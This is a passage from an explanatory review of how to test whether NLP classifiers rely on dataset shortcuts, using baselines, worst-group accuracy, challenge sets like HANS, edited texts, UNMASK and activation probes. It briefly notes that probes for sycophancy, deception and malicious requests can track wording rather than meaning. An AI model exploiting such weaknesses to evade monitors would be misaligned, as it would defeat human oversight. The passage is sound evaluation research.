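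A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, so it would be wrong on every item it had previously got right. RoBERTa gave the new correct label for 76% to 90% of the items in five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, where neutral pairs became entailments, it scored 42% (21 of 50). A word-count model that was also given both sentences scored only 16% over all 300 items. So two models trained on the same data relied on its cues to very different degrees.

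RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the edited items, well below its usual 91%, even though the originals came from the part of the dataset that is easy for simple models. Cues in the hypothesis probably still influenced some of its answers, although the rewritten premises may also have been harder. The title's "but they don't" is therefore a little too strong. The experiment does show that the model used the premise in most cases, which a 70% baseline had not settled.

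### Baselines for current models

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applies the same test to a label closer to the contested kind. It trains classifiers on the internal activity of two language models to detect sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. As a control, it also trains a word-count model on the text of the answers. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The word-count model scored between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the classifiers trained on internal activity. Any claim that those classifiers detect more than wording has to rest on that small difference.

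*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each answer scored about as well as those trained on whole answers. Good answers may be recognisable early on, or the models may be relying on apologies and set phrases, which also tend to come at the start. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had only the claim with systems that also searched for evidence. On climate claims from social media, a claim-only model had the highest accuracy, at 61.8%. On scientific claims written by experts, the trained claim-only models stayed below 47%, while the best system with evidence reached 70.2%. The climate result is probably due partly to the claim-only models having trained on the dataset's labels, which the general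 language models had not, and partly to the searches often returning poor evidence.

Large language models complicate the test because they have so much prior knowledge from training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options from multiple-choice exams without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions, which usually have four options. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but they often guessed what the missing question was. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer, but it seems clear that some of this success came from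 skill.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) score the same baseline before and after training to separate what a model already knows from the patterns it learns from a dataset. They divide the test items into parts, usually five, train on all but one, score the remaining part, and repeat until they have scored every item. Their benchmarks ask questions about images or videos, which they withhold from the model. On one test of spatial reasoning, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7, and more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, training lowered the score by 0.7, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Models that succeed there without the image rely mostly on what they already know. The same comparison would suit the emotion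 dataset, where a large rise after training on topic words would point to something specific to its labels.

Sometimes a baseline works because of a labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that ignores an agent's record and always blames the last step. It was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failures in their own dataset, the agent had given up, and no single step had made failure unavoidable. The convention was to label the point where it gave up, usually at the end. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66, and on failures of that kind the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a model beats the best such rule instead of its raw accuracy.

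Whether a model uses the cues that a baseline finds may depend on whether it was trained on the dataset's labels. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, researchers had planted one error in each of 311 runs of an agent playing a text game. A word-count model that scored each step separately found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them. The agent's written reasoning also almost always stopped right after the error, which was an obvious trace of the planting.

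Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which removed the trace without moving the error. Two small language models trained on the labels had scored almost 100%, but they now lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. On the emotion dataset, too, only models with a classifier trained on the official labels had large leads over people, so they are the most likely to depend on any cues a baseline finds there.

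## Testing on data where the cue and the label come apart

A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a cue, but the full model may not rely on it. A more direct test is to score the full model on items where the cue points to the wrong answer. Even a dataset with a strong artefact usually has some of these, such as friendly comments that mention a referee. The test requires only choosing different test items or looking more closely at the scores on existing ones, without rewriting any texts.

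### Accuracy for each combination of cue and label

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, half of them toxic, and the word "referee" appears in 90% of the toxic comments and 10% of the others. A model might score as follows:

| Comments | Number | Model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with "referee" | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Toxic, without "referee" | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Not toxic, with "referee" | 50 | 10 | 20% |
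| Not toxic, without "referee" | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 907 | 90.7% |

The average of 90.7% is hardly better than the 90% that a model would get by looking only for "referee". The model is right on only 25 of the 100 comments where the word is misleading. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure for any combination of cue and label, is 20%. If its accuracy in each of the four groups stayed the same on a forum where "referee" was equally common in toxic and harmless comments, its average would fall to 61.5%.

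Dividing the comments by the cue alone would hide the problem. The model is right on 90.2% of the comments with "referee" and 91.2% of those without it, because the mistakes in each group fall on a small minority of comments.

This test takes little work if the dataset is large, but someone has to identify the cue first, and the groups that matter most are usually the smallest. With 50 comments in the worst group, the 95% interval for its 20% figure runs from 11% to 33%.

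The best-known real example is CivilComments. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models on unfamiliar data, includes a version with 450,000 comments. At least 10 crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority vote became its label. Workers also marked which of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, each comment mentioned. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

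Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on this dataset in 2026 as the starting point for their editing and retraining experiments. Its average accuracy was 92.6% and its worst-group accuracy was 59.0%. RoBERTa, usually the stronger model, had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7%.

BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. This suggests that it doesn't treat every mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, because it would then do worst on harmless comments that mention one.

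Part of the explanation is that toxic comments are rare. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) puts their share at 8.0% of the full collection of two million comments. A model that always answered "not toxic" would be right 92% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. In *WILDS*, a smaller version of BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Showing it toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, without using any information about identities, raised this to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from a general tendency to answer "not toxic" too often.

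The effect of identity is easier to see in models trained to do about equally well on both labels. These models correctly classified 92.6% of the harmless comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. On toxic comments the order was reversed, with 69.2% accuracy for comments that mention Christians and 79.6% for those that mention Black people. The models seem biased towards "not toxic" when a comment mentions Christians and towards "toxic" when it mentions Black people. The group with the lowest accuracy also depends on the model. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), it was harmless comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%. The accuracies of all 16 groups are therefore much more informative than the lowest one alone.

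Even these gaps may not come from a shortcut. *WILDS* raises the possibility that annotators disagree more about comments that mention certain identities, which would make the official labels for those comments less reliable and lower any model's score on them. Scoring individual annotators on the same 16 groups would help check this.

Testing one cue at a time can also miss a failure. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified classifier that adds up the evidence for each answer. Suppose the genuine evidence has a weight of 2, and "referee" and swearing each have a weight of 1.5. If only one of these two cues is misleading, the right answer scores 2 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the classifier is correct. If both are misleading, the right answer scores 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the classifier is wrong every time. Testing the cues in combination would reveal this, but each extra cue doubles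 the number of groups of test examples and makes each group smaller.

### HANS, a challenge set for word overlap

When a dataset has too few items that contradict a cue, researchers can collect or write more. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with a challenge set called HANS. They suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This rule works well on the MNLI training data, where 2,158 such pairs were entailments and only 261 were not.

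HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, all with complete word overlap, and half are not entailments. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Other pairs test narrower versions of the rule. "The doctor near the actor danced" ends with the words "the actor danced" but does not entail that the actor danced. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete clause "the artist slept", which doesn't follow either.

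BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was right on about 98% of the entailments and 12% of the other pairs, for a total of 55%. A model that guessed would have a similar total, but it would score near 50% on both halves. Hard items alone tend to push a model towards chance, so to score this far below chance on one half, BERT must have consistently preferred the wrong answer.

Human results on HANS support this interpretation. Crowd workers scored 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MNLI, so the HANS pairs are harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS, scoring 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments. Three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers' score excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who failed at least one very easy check question.

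Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 runs show how much two models can differ after training on the same data:

| HANS items | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Not entailed: same words, different structure | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Not entailed: unbroken sequence of words | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Not entailed: complete clause | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| All items, including entailments | 52.4% | 74.5% |

RoBERTa scores much higher overall, but it still gets most items wrong in two of the three misleading categories. BERT's 9.5% is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while its accuracy on MNLI varied by only 0.2. Models that score about the same on an ordinary test can therefore depend on a shortcut to different degrees, so testing only one run is risky.

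A good score on a challenge set is evidence only about the cues its developers thought of. HANS, for example, doesn't test for negation. A bad score could mean that the sentences are unfamiliar to the classifier. To reduce this risk, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

A challenge set also loses much of its value once models train on similar items. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS. But when they left out pairs in which a passive first sentence entails the second, and kept pairs in which it doesn't, BERT got every pair of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, labelling pairs "not entailed" whenever the first sentence was passive.

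### Reversing the link in misinformation data

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a harsher test on 16 datasets of true and false news, rumours and claims. They studied four cues: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They kept the texts unchanged but altered how they were split between training and test data. For instance, most false items in the training data might be negative in sentiment and most true ones positive, and the reverse in the test data. As a control, they trained on a random sample of the same size.

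The results varied widely. On Pheme, a rumour dataset, reversing sentiment lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from 89.7% to 31.0%. Reversing style lowered its accuracy on eight of the 16 datasets, made no difference on five and raised it on three. Some of these test sets must have been tiny, as the two Pheme figures are consistent with 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts, so that they could add cues themselves. They again paired the cues with the labels differently in training and testing:

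| What the rewriting changed | Five trained detectors | Two prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original texts) | 77–80% | 54–59% |
| General wording | 11–23% | 53–55% |
| Sentiment | 9–19% | 52–53% |
| Tone | 7–15% | 54–56% |
| Word choice | 6–16% | 54–57% |
| Supposed age or gender of the author | 73–75% | 53–55% |

The detectors' accuracy on rewritten texts changed only slightly under ordinary training, so the rewriting itself was not the problem. A detector that scores 7% has learned the added cue extremely well. But these figures measure how readily a detector learns a cue that researchers have tied to the label, not how much it relies on tone when trained on the original data. If every formal text in the training data is true and every informal one is false, nothing in the data indicates whether the developers care about truth or tone.

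The language models' accuracy fell by at most about six points. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models pick up deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that the models were not trained on the datasets' labels, so they could not have learned the added link. Their accuracy was also low to begin with, which left little room for it to fall. Mistral and Llama 3, the two models tested, are old, and the experiment would be more informative with models that start at 80% accuracy.

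Age and gender had only a small effect on the detectors, but this may be because the rewriting barely added those cues. Human reviewers could hardly tell which age or gender the rewriting was supposed to suggest, with a kappa of 0.035, compared with 0.90 for sentiment, tone and word choice.

### Holding out topics, authors, sources and periods

All of these tests require a suspected cue. Researchers without one can keep whole topics, authors, sources or periods out of the training data and test the model on them. Holding out authors exposes a reliance on personal phrases, and holding out a later year exposes a reliance on names and events in the news. A random split would hide both, as it does with prolific crowd workers.

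A useful test for the emotion dataset would hold out from training every tweet that ended in one hashtag, such as #strange. A model that has learned to recognise surprise from the other surprise hashtags should still recognise it in many of these tweets. If it fails, it may have learned a separate set of phrases for each hashtag, or the #strange tweets may not express surprise at all. The test would require the original hashtags, which Saravia and colleagues replaced with a placeholder.

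Holding out groups requires a record of who wrote each item, where and when. It also leaves less data for training, and a dataset with five topics gives only five results, which may differ widely. The test can't detect a cue that works in every group. For example, if annotators misread a dialect on every forum, holding out one forum won't reveal the error.

A model can also do badly on a new topic without having relied on artefacts. It may never have encountered the insults that chess players use, or the new items may be harder. *WILDS* gives an example of the second problem, from a task of finding heads of wheat in photographs. A model trained on European photographs scored 77.1% on others from Europe and 51.2% on photographs from other continents, a drop of about 26 points. The researchers then replaced some of the training photographs with half of the new ones and tested on the other half.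 The retrained model scored 63.3% on that half, and the original model scored 49.6%. So about 14 points of the drop came from unfamiliarity, and most of the rest probably came from the new photographs being harder.

The same check would work for topics in text, but it measures only difficulty. A model retrained on half of the new comments may improve by learning the new topic's shortcuts.

### Another dataset with the same label

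A second dataset usually has different writers, topics, annotators and instructions. Testing on it can expose artefacts found throughout the original dataset, such as a habit of its annotators. It also requires no new labelling, because the second dataset is already labelled.

The drawback of testing on another dataset is that many things change at once. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, point out that even people's scores differ by 10 points between two reading tests, SQuAD and NewsQA. With contested labels, the definition may change too. A model that had learned the hashtag rule perfectly would still lose points on *GoEmotions*, where readers chose the emotions. Its score would also depend on which of the dataset's 27 emotions were counted as "joy".

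A high score on the second dataset proves little if both datasets share the artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT models, trained only on MNLI, scored 80.1% on SNLI but were right on only about 5% of the misleading HANS pairs, so the SNLI score is weak evidence that they had learned inference in general. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to order for both MNLI and SNLI, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that any inference dataset made this way would encourage the word-overlap rule.

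Two toxicity datasets can share an artefact if the teams that built them used similar keyword searches to find comments. It therefore helps to choose a second dataset that differs in the step suspected of causing the artefact. If that step is the keyword search, the second dataset should be a random sample of comments, even if this means labelling many harmless ones.

### Comparing the model's drop with people's

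Suppose a toxicity model scores 90% on its own dataset and 74% on a new one. The model may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, the new comments may be harder to classify, or the new annotators may have defined toxicity differently. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these caused the drop.

The remedy is to have people label samples from both datasets, with the same instructions each time, and to compare their drop with the model's. Here are two possible results:

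| | Old data | New data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| People, if they struggle too | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| People, if only the model struggles | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

The useful figure is the model's extra drop:

extra drop = model's drop − people's drop

The model's extra drop, meaning its fall in score minus people's, equals its lead over people on the old data minus its lead on the new data. Comparing the two falls therefore measures how much of the model's lead carries over. If people's scores fall nearly as much as the model's and the extra drop is one point, a lead of 10 points shrinks to nine. If people's scores hardly fall and the extra drop is 15 points, the same lead becomes a deficit of five.

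When people's scores drop as much as the model's, the new data is probably harder or uses a different definition. Researchers can find out which by having a separate panel label both the old and new comments under the old definition. The old comments need relabelling because the panel's answers may differ from the official labels there too. If the model agrees with the panel about as often on the new comments as on the old ones, most of the drop comes from the change of definition. If the model agrees with the panel less often on the new comments and the panel's members also disagree more among themselves, the new comments are probably harder.

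If people receive the new dataset's guidelines, they can adapt to its definition of the label, while the model can't. The model's extra drop in score will then look like evidence of a shortcut, even though the change in definition caused it.

Even with the same instructions, a large extra drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The model may have learned the old dataset's labelling convention, or it may not know slang that people know from elsewhere. And a shortcut that works on both datasets wouldn't show up in the extra drop.

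Miller and colleagues made this comparison for SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a short passage. They followed the original procedure closely, with the same instructions and equivalent pay, but took passages from new sources. As a check, they also built a new test from Wikipedia, the original source, and scores there changed by only 1.5 points on average. They then tested more than 100 models. The drops are in F1 points, which here measure how many words an answer shares with an official one:

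| New source | Average model's drop | People's drop | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

Messy writing or unclear questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the models' problems with Reddit and Amazon, because people's scores dropped only slightly. However, these people were the researchers, who had each practised on 500 questions and compared their answers with the official ones. Ordinary annotators' scores might have dropped more, especially on a contested label.

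The comparison also needs far more human labels than most projects collect, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. In the example where only the model struggles, the extra drop of 15 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, assuming 200 comments in each sample and independent errors. With 48 items, as in the human test on the emotion dataset, the margin would be 22 points. Reducing it to five points would require about 930 comments from each dataset.

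## Changing one feature at a time, in the text or inside the model

The writers, topics and labels may all change in a new dataset, and any of these changes can lower a model's score. A more direct way to find out why a model gives an answer is to change only one feature of a text and run the model again.

Suppose every toxic comment in a football dataset contains both an insult and the word "referee", and no harmless comment contains either. A model that relies on insults and a model that relies on "referee" will classify every comment the same way, so no analysis of their outputs on this dataset can tell them apart. Deleting "referee" from an insulting comment can tell them apart, because only the second model's output will change. Alavi similarly argues that two causal accounts can fit training data equally well but imply that different cues will keep working elsewhere.

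### Edits that should change the label and edits that should not

Take the comment "That referee is an idiot", and suppose that everyone agrees it is toxic:

| Edited comment | Correct label | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "That gardener is an idiot" | Still toxic | The model relies on "referee" |
| "That referee is a genius" | No longer toxic | The model pays too little attention to the insult |

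A good test needs some edits that should change the label and some that should not. A model that calls everything toxic would pass if none of the edits should change the label. With two labels, a model that switched its answer after every edit would pass if all of them should.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, mostly used edits that change the label. They slightly altered test items from ten datasets, and they call the altered versions of an item its contrast set. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, wrote the edits without checking them against a model, to avoid collecting only that model's weak points. Most edits took one to three minutes.

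To check that the edited items were not simply harder, the researchers also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and their edited versions from four datasets. Nobody answered items that they had edited. Three of the four were:

| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
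| Does a statement support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |

When judging sentiment in the original film reviews, BERT scored within half a point of human specialists, but on the edited reviews it scored almost 10 points below them. Ordinary annotators might have found the edits more confusing than the specialists did.

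Gardner and colleagues also found that BERT was right on both versions of a review 77.8% of the time. If BERT's 93.8% also holds for the reviews they chose to edit, that is about as low as its accuracies on the original and edited reviews allow, so it was hardly ever wrong on both versions. In about one pair in five, then, it was right on only one version, because the edit changed the correct label but not BERT's answer.

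As with challenge sets, a good score doesn't prove that the model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Rewritten reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers rewrite about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Others put words like "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to make praise sound sarcastic.

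The researchers trained models on the original reviews, the revised ones or both, and tested them on both versions of 488 other reviews:

| Training reviews | Word-count model, original | Word-count model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

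In the first row, the word-count model would have scored 20% on the revised reviews if it had ignored the edits, because it would have been right only where it had been wrong before. It scored 51%, which suggests that it responded to many of the edits, but in other reviews the unchanged words outweighed them.

Some of those unchanged words were about genre. The word-count model had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data each genre appears about equally often with both labels and no longer helps predict the label. The unchanged genre words probably also explain why the model trained only on revised reviews did so badly on the originals. Reversing every review's label also reverses the link between genre and label, so "horror" would have become a sign of a positive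 review.

BERT's accuracy fell only five points on the revised reviews, and part of that drop may come from the rewriting. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The revised reviews therefore have a recognisable style, which a model trained on original reviews may not handle well.

There is also more than one way to reverse a review. Two workers revised each one, and on average they overlapped on only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. A model may respond to one worker's edit but not to the other's, so a single edit per text gives only a rough idea of how the model behaves.

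### New human judgements for edited texts

The researchers checked the rewritten reviews themselves, since few people would dispute that "8 stars out of 10" belongs in a positive review, and rejected about 2%. For rewritten inference pairs, they asked three new workers to judge each pair, settled any disagreements themselves, and discarded about 9% of this data.

With a contested label, the editor's intention is an even weaker guide, because replacing "Catholics" with "landlords" makes a comment harmless under some definitions but not others. New annotators therefore need to judge every edited text without knowing what the edit was meant to do. Ideally, different people read the two versions, because anyone who sees both will notice the change and may guess its purpose.

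The share of annotators who choose each label is more useful here than a majority vote. Suppose nine out of ten annotators call the original comment toxic, but only six out of ten say this about the edited version. A model whose probability of "toxic" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has changed as much as the readers did. If it falls to 0.1, the model has overreacted. The useful figure is

excess shift = change in the model's probability − change in the share of annotators

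which in the second case is −0.8 − (−0.3) = −0.5. This makes sense only if the model's probabilities normally match the shares of annotators fairly well. The average over many texts is also more reliable than the figure for one, since ten people give only a rough share.

Edits that change the label by mistake can make even a perfect model seem to rely on a shortcut. Let c be the share of accepted edits after which the model changes its answer, and δ the share of accepted edits that wrongly altered the label. The model may have changed its answer on all of these bad edits or on none of them, so the rate v at which it changes its answer on valid edits satisfies

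(c − δ) / (1 − δ) ≤ v ≤ c / (1 − δ)

If the model changes its answer after 12% of edits and 10% of the edits are bad, v could be between 2% and 13%. Alavi uses the upper limit to bound a model's error, and estimates δ, the share of bad edits, by having people check a random sample of the accepted edits.

### UNMASK's search for cues that a model uses

Somebody normally has to suspect a cue before they can edit it. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to automate both steps.

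First, the language model GPT-4o reads batches of training items without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a rule a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". On MNLI it suggested 625 rules from a sample of 5,000 pairs. Automatic checks removed faulty and duplicate rules, which left 172.

UNMASK then searches 70% of the sample for rules linked to a label and tests those rules on the other 30%. It ranks the rules that pass by the strength of the link, how common the pattern is and how well it predicts the label, and keeps the top ten. Next, it runs a quick screening with the classifier under test, using items where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, to check whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.

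The main test uses edits that should preserve the label. GPT-4o rewrites an item to remove the cue, and the rule confirms that the cue is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the new text without knowing which label to expect, and UNMASK discards the edit if the label has changed. Finally, the classifier reads both versions, and UNMASK calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

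where the label is the one that the cue points to. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a significance test gives p < 0.01. Measuring the probability is more sensitive than counting changed answers. When several cues support the same answer, removing one may weaken the answer without reversing it.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues in MNLI and RoBERTa used six. Six of the ten were:

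| Cue | Label it points to | Odds ratio | BERT's average drop, in points | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| Both sentences contain an absolute word, but only one of these is negative | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
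| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The result for the last cue is less clear than "neither" suggests. BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues it is counted as using. The researchers calculate that, with only 27 edited pairs, the test would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. It therefore can't show that BERT ignores this cue.

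RoBERTa gives better evidence that a model can ignore a cue strongly linked to the label. It hardly responded to three cues that BERT used, although those cues had odds ratios between 3.4 and 8.1.

Comparing the two models on the same edits also helps show whether bad edits caused the drops. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits by hand and found that five had altered the relationship between the sentences, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect model's average probability of "contradiction" could fall by up to 10 points. But RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edits for those three cues, so bad edits are unlikely to explain BERT's drops there. Bad edits could explain part of the drop for negation, where both models' predictions changed.

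Removing a cue can also make a text harder to classify. If two sentences share fewer words, it may be harder to see that one follows from the other, and even a competent model may become less certain. In his own image experiments, Alavi compares each edit with a placebo, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. For text, the placebo could be a rewrite of similar length that keeps the cue.

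### The sentiment words that BERT seemed not to use

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST-2, and found ten cues in each. Nearly all were sets of evaluative words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Only 13 of the 20 cues had enough examples for the editing test, and BERT used none of those 13. The average change in probability was 0.67 points on IMDb and 0.26 on SST-2, in a single training run.

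The researchers expected this result and consider it correct, because words like "excellent" in a review express what the label records. But the test only measures whether a model depends on a cue, so it can't show whether the model should.

On CivilComments, UNMASK counted both models as using all ten cues. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. UNMASK lists these words as a spurious cue, but insults are as much a part of toxicity as "excellent" is of praise.

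The sentiment result is more likely due to the many other clues in the reviews. IMDb reviews average 231 words, and an edit has to leave the review clearly positive or negative. If a reviewer calls a film "terrible", "dull" and "a waste of money", removing "terrible" may hardly affect a model that relies on all three.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge other limits. An edit can't keep everything else in a text fixed. When several cues occur together, rewriting removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each cue's effect. Most importantly, UNMASK's coded rules can't capture topic or style. On the emotion dataset, UNMASK could test the word "customers", but not whether a model associates complaints about work with anger.

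### Attribution scores

Attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on the model's answer, for example by hiding different parts and recording how the output changes. Researchers can use them without a list of suspected cues. A high score for "referee" in a toxic comment shows that the word affected the model's answer, but not whether the model treats football as a sign of toxicity or recognised the referee as the target of an insult.

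Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested attribution on shortcuts they had set up. They trained one classifier on recordings in which applause always came with laughter, and four others on similar pairs of sounds. Four of the five did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing, so they had learned the shortcut.

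The researchers then silenced short segments of the recordings to find the ones that mattered most. Six audio models described those segments, and a language model identified recurring descriptions. This exposed three of the four shortcuts, including the use of laughter to detect applause. For birds recorded in the wind, the method produced only "continuous sound". It also reported explosions in ordinary applause, apparently because the audio models misidentified the sound. The test covered only five classifiers, but the results suggest that attribution is good at finding possible shortcuts, which researchers can then check with edits.

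### What a probe detects

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it expresses anger. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the property, but this information may be about the property itself or only about the words that usually accompany it.

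*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the internal feature that best tracked excitement in a Llama model promoted the words "festival", "concert", "music" and "camping". The one for boredom promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience". These features seem to track scenes typical of the emotions rather than the emotions themselves, much as a classifier trained on hashtag labels might learn to treat "concert" as a sign of joy.

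A probe's training data also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight truth, lie and deception probes that differ mainly in their training data. It points out that some probes presented as deception detectors in effect detect lies. The difference matters because people can deceive without saying anything false. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly reports that probes for malicious requests relied on set phrasing and typical words instead of meaning.

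*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested whether emotion probes detect an emotion or the words for it. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions without naming them. One shows a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so that topic alone would not identify it. The study also used 96 neutral scenes on the same topics, and 80 ordinary texts with explicit emotion words for comparison.

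In all six language models tested, probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones perfectly. Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder without the emotion words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores fell by 1.1–1.9% in the larger models and 4.6–6.7% in the smallest. The probes can therefore identify emotions without explicit emotion words, though less accurately.

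Keeman concludes that the models are not just spotting keywords. That is convincing for emotion words, but "urn" is also a strong clue to grief. Keeman checked the scenes for obvious clues using fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions. A word-count model trained on the scenes would be a stricter check, because it could learn clues like "urn" that are not on any list. Also, one person wrote all the emotional scenes, so their style may have helped the probes.

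A harder test uses wording that points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for a less contested property, the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the accuracy of probes on one model fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while that of a word-count model fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes had learned more than vocabulary, but the misleading wording still reduced their accuracy by about a third. A similar test for emotion could use texts that describe a bereavement at a festival or a happy reunion at a funeral.

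Changing a number can also alter a text's meaning while keeping its vocabulary. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied patterns of activity linked to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a quantity to check that these patterns responded to more than surface cues.

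### Removing a concept from the activations

Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it. A model may represent an emotion because doing so helps predict the next word, but not use that representation when classifying a text. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in two small Qwen models. They used *GoEmotions* to find directions in the activations that correspond to eight emotions, such as joy and anger. A probe given only a text's scores along these directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger.

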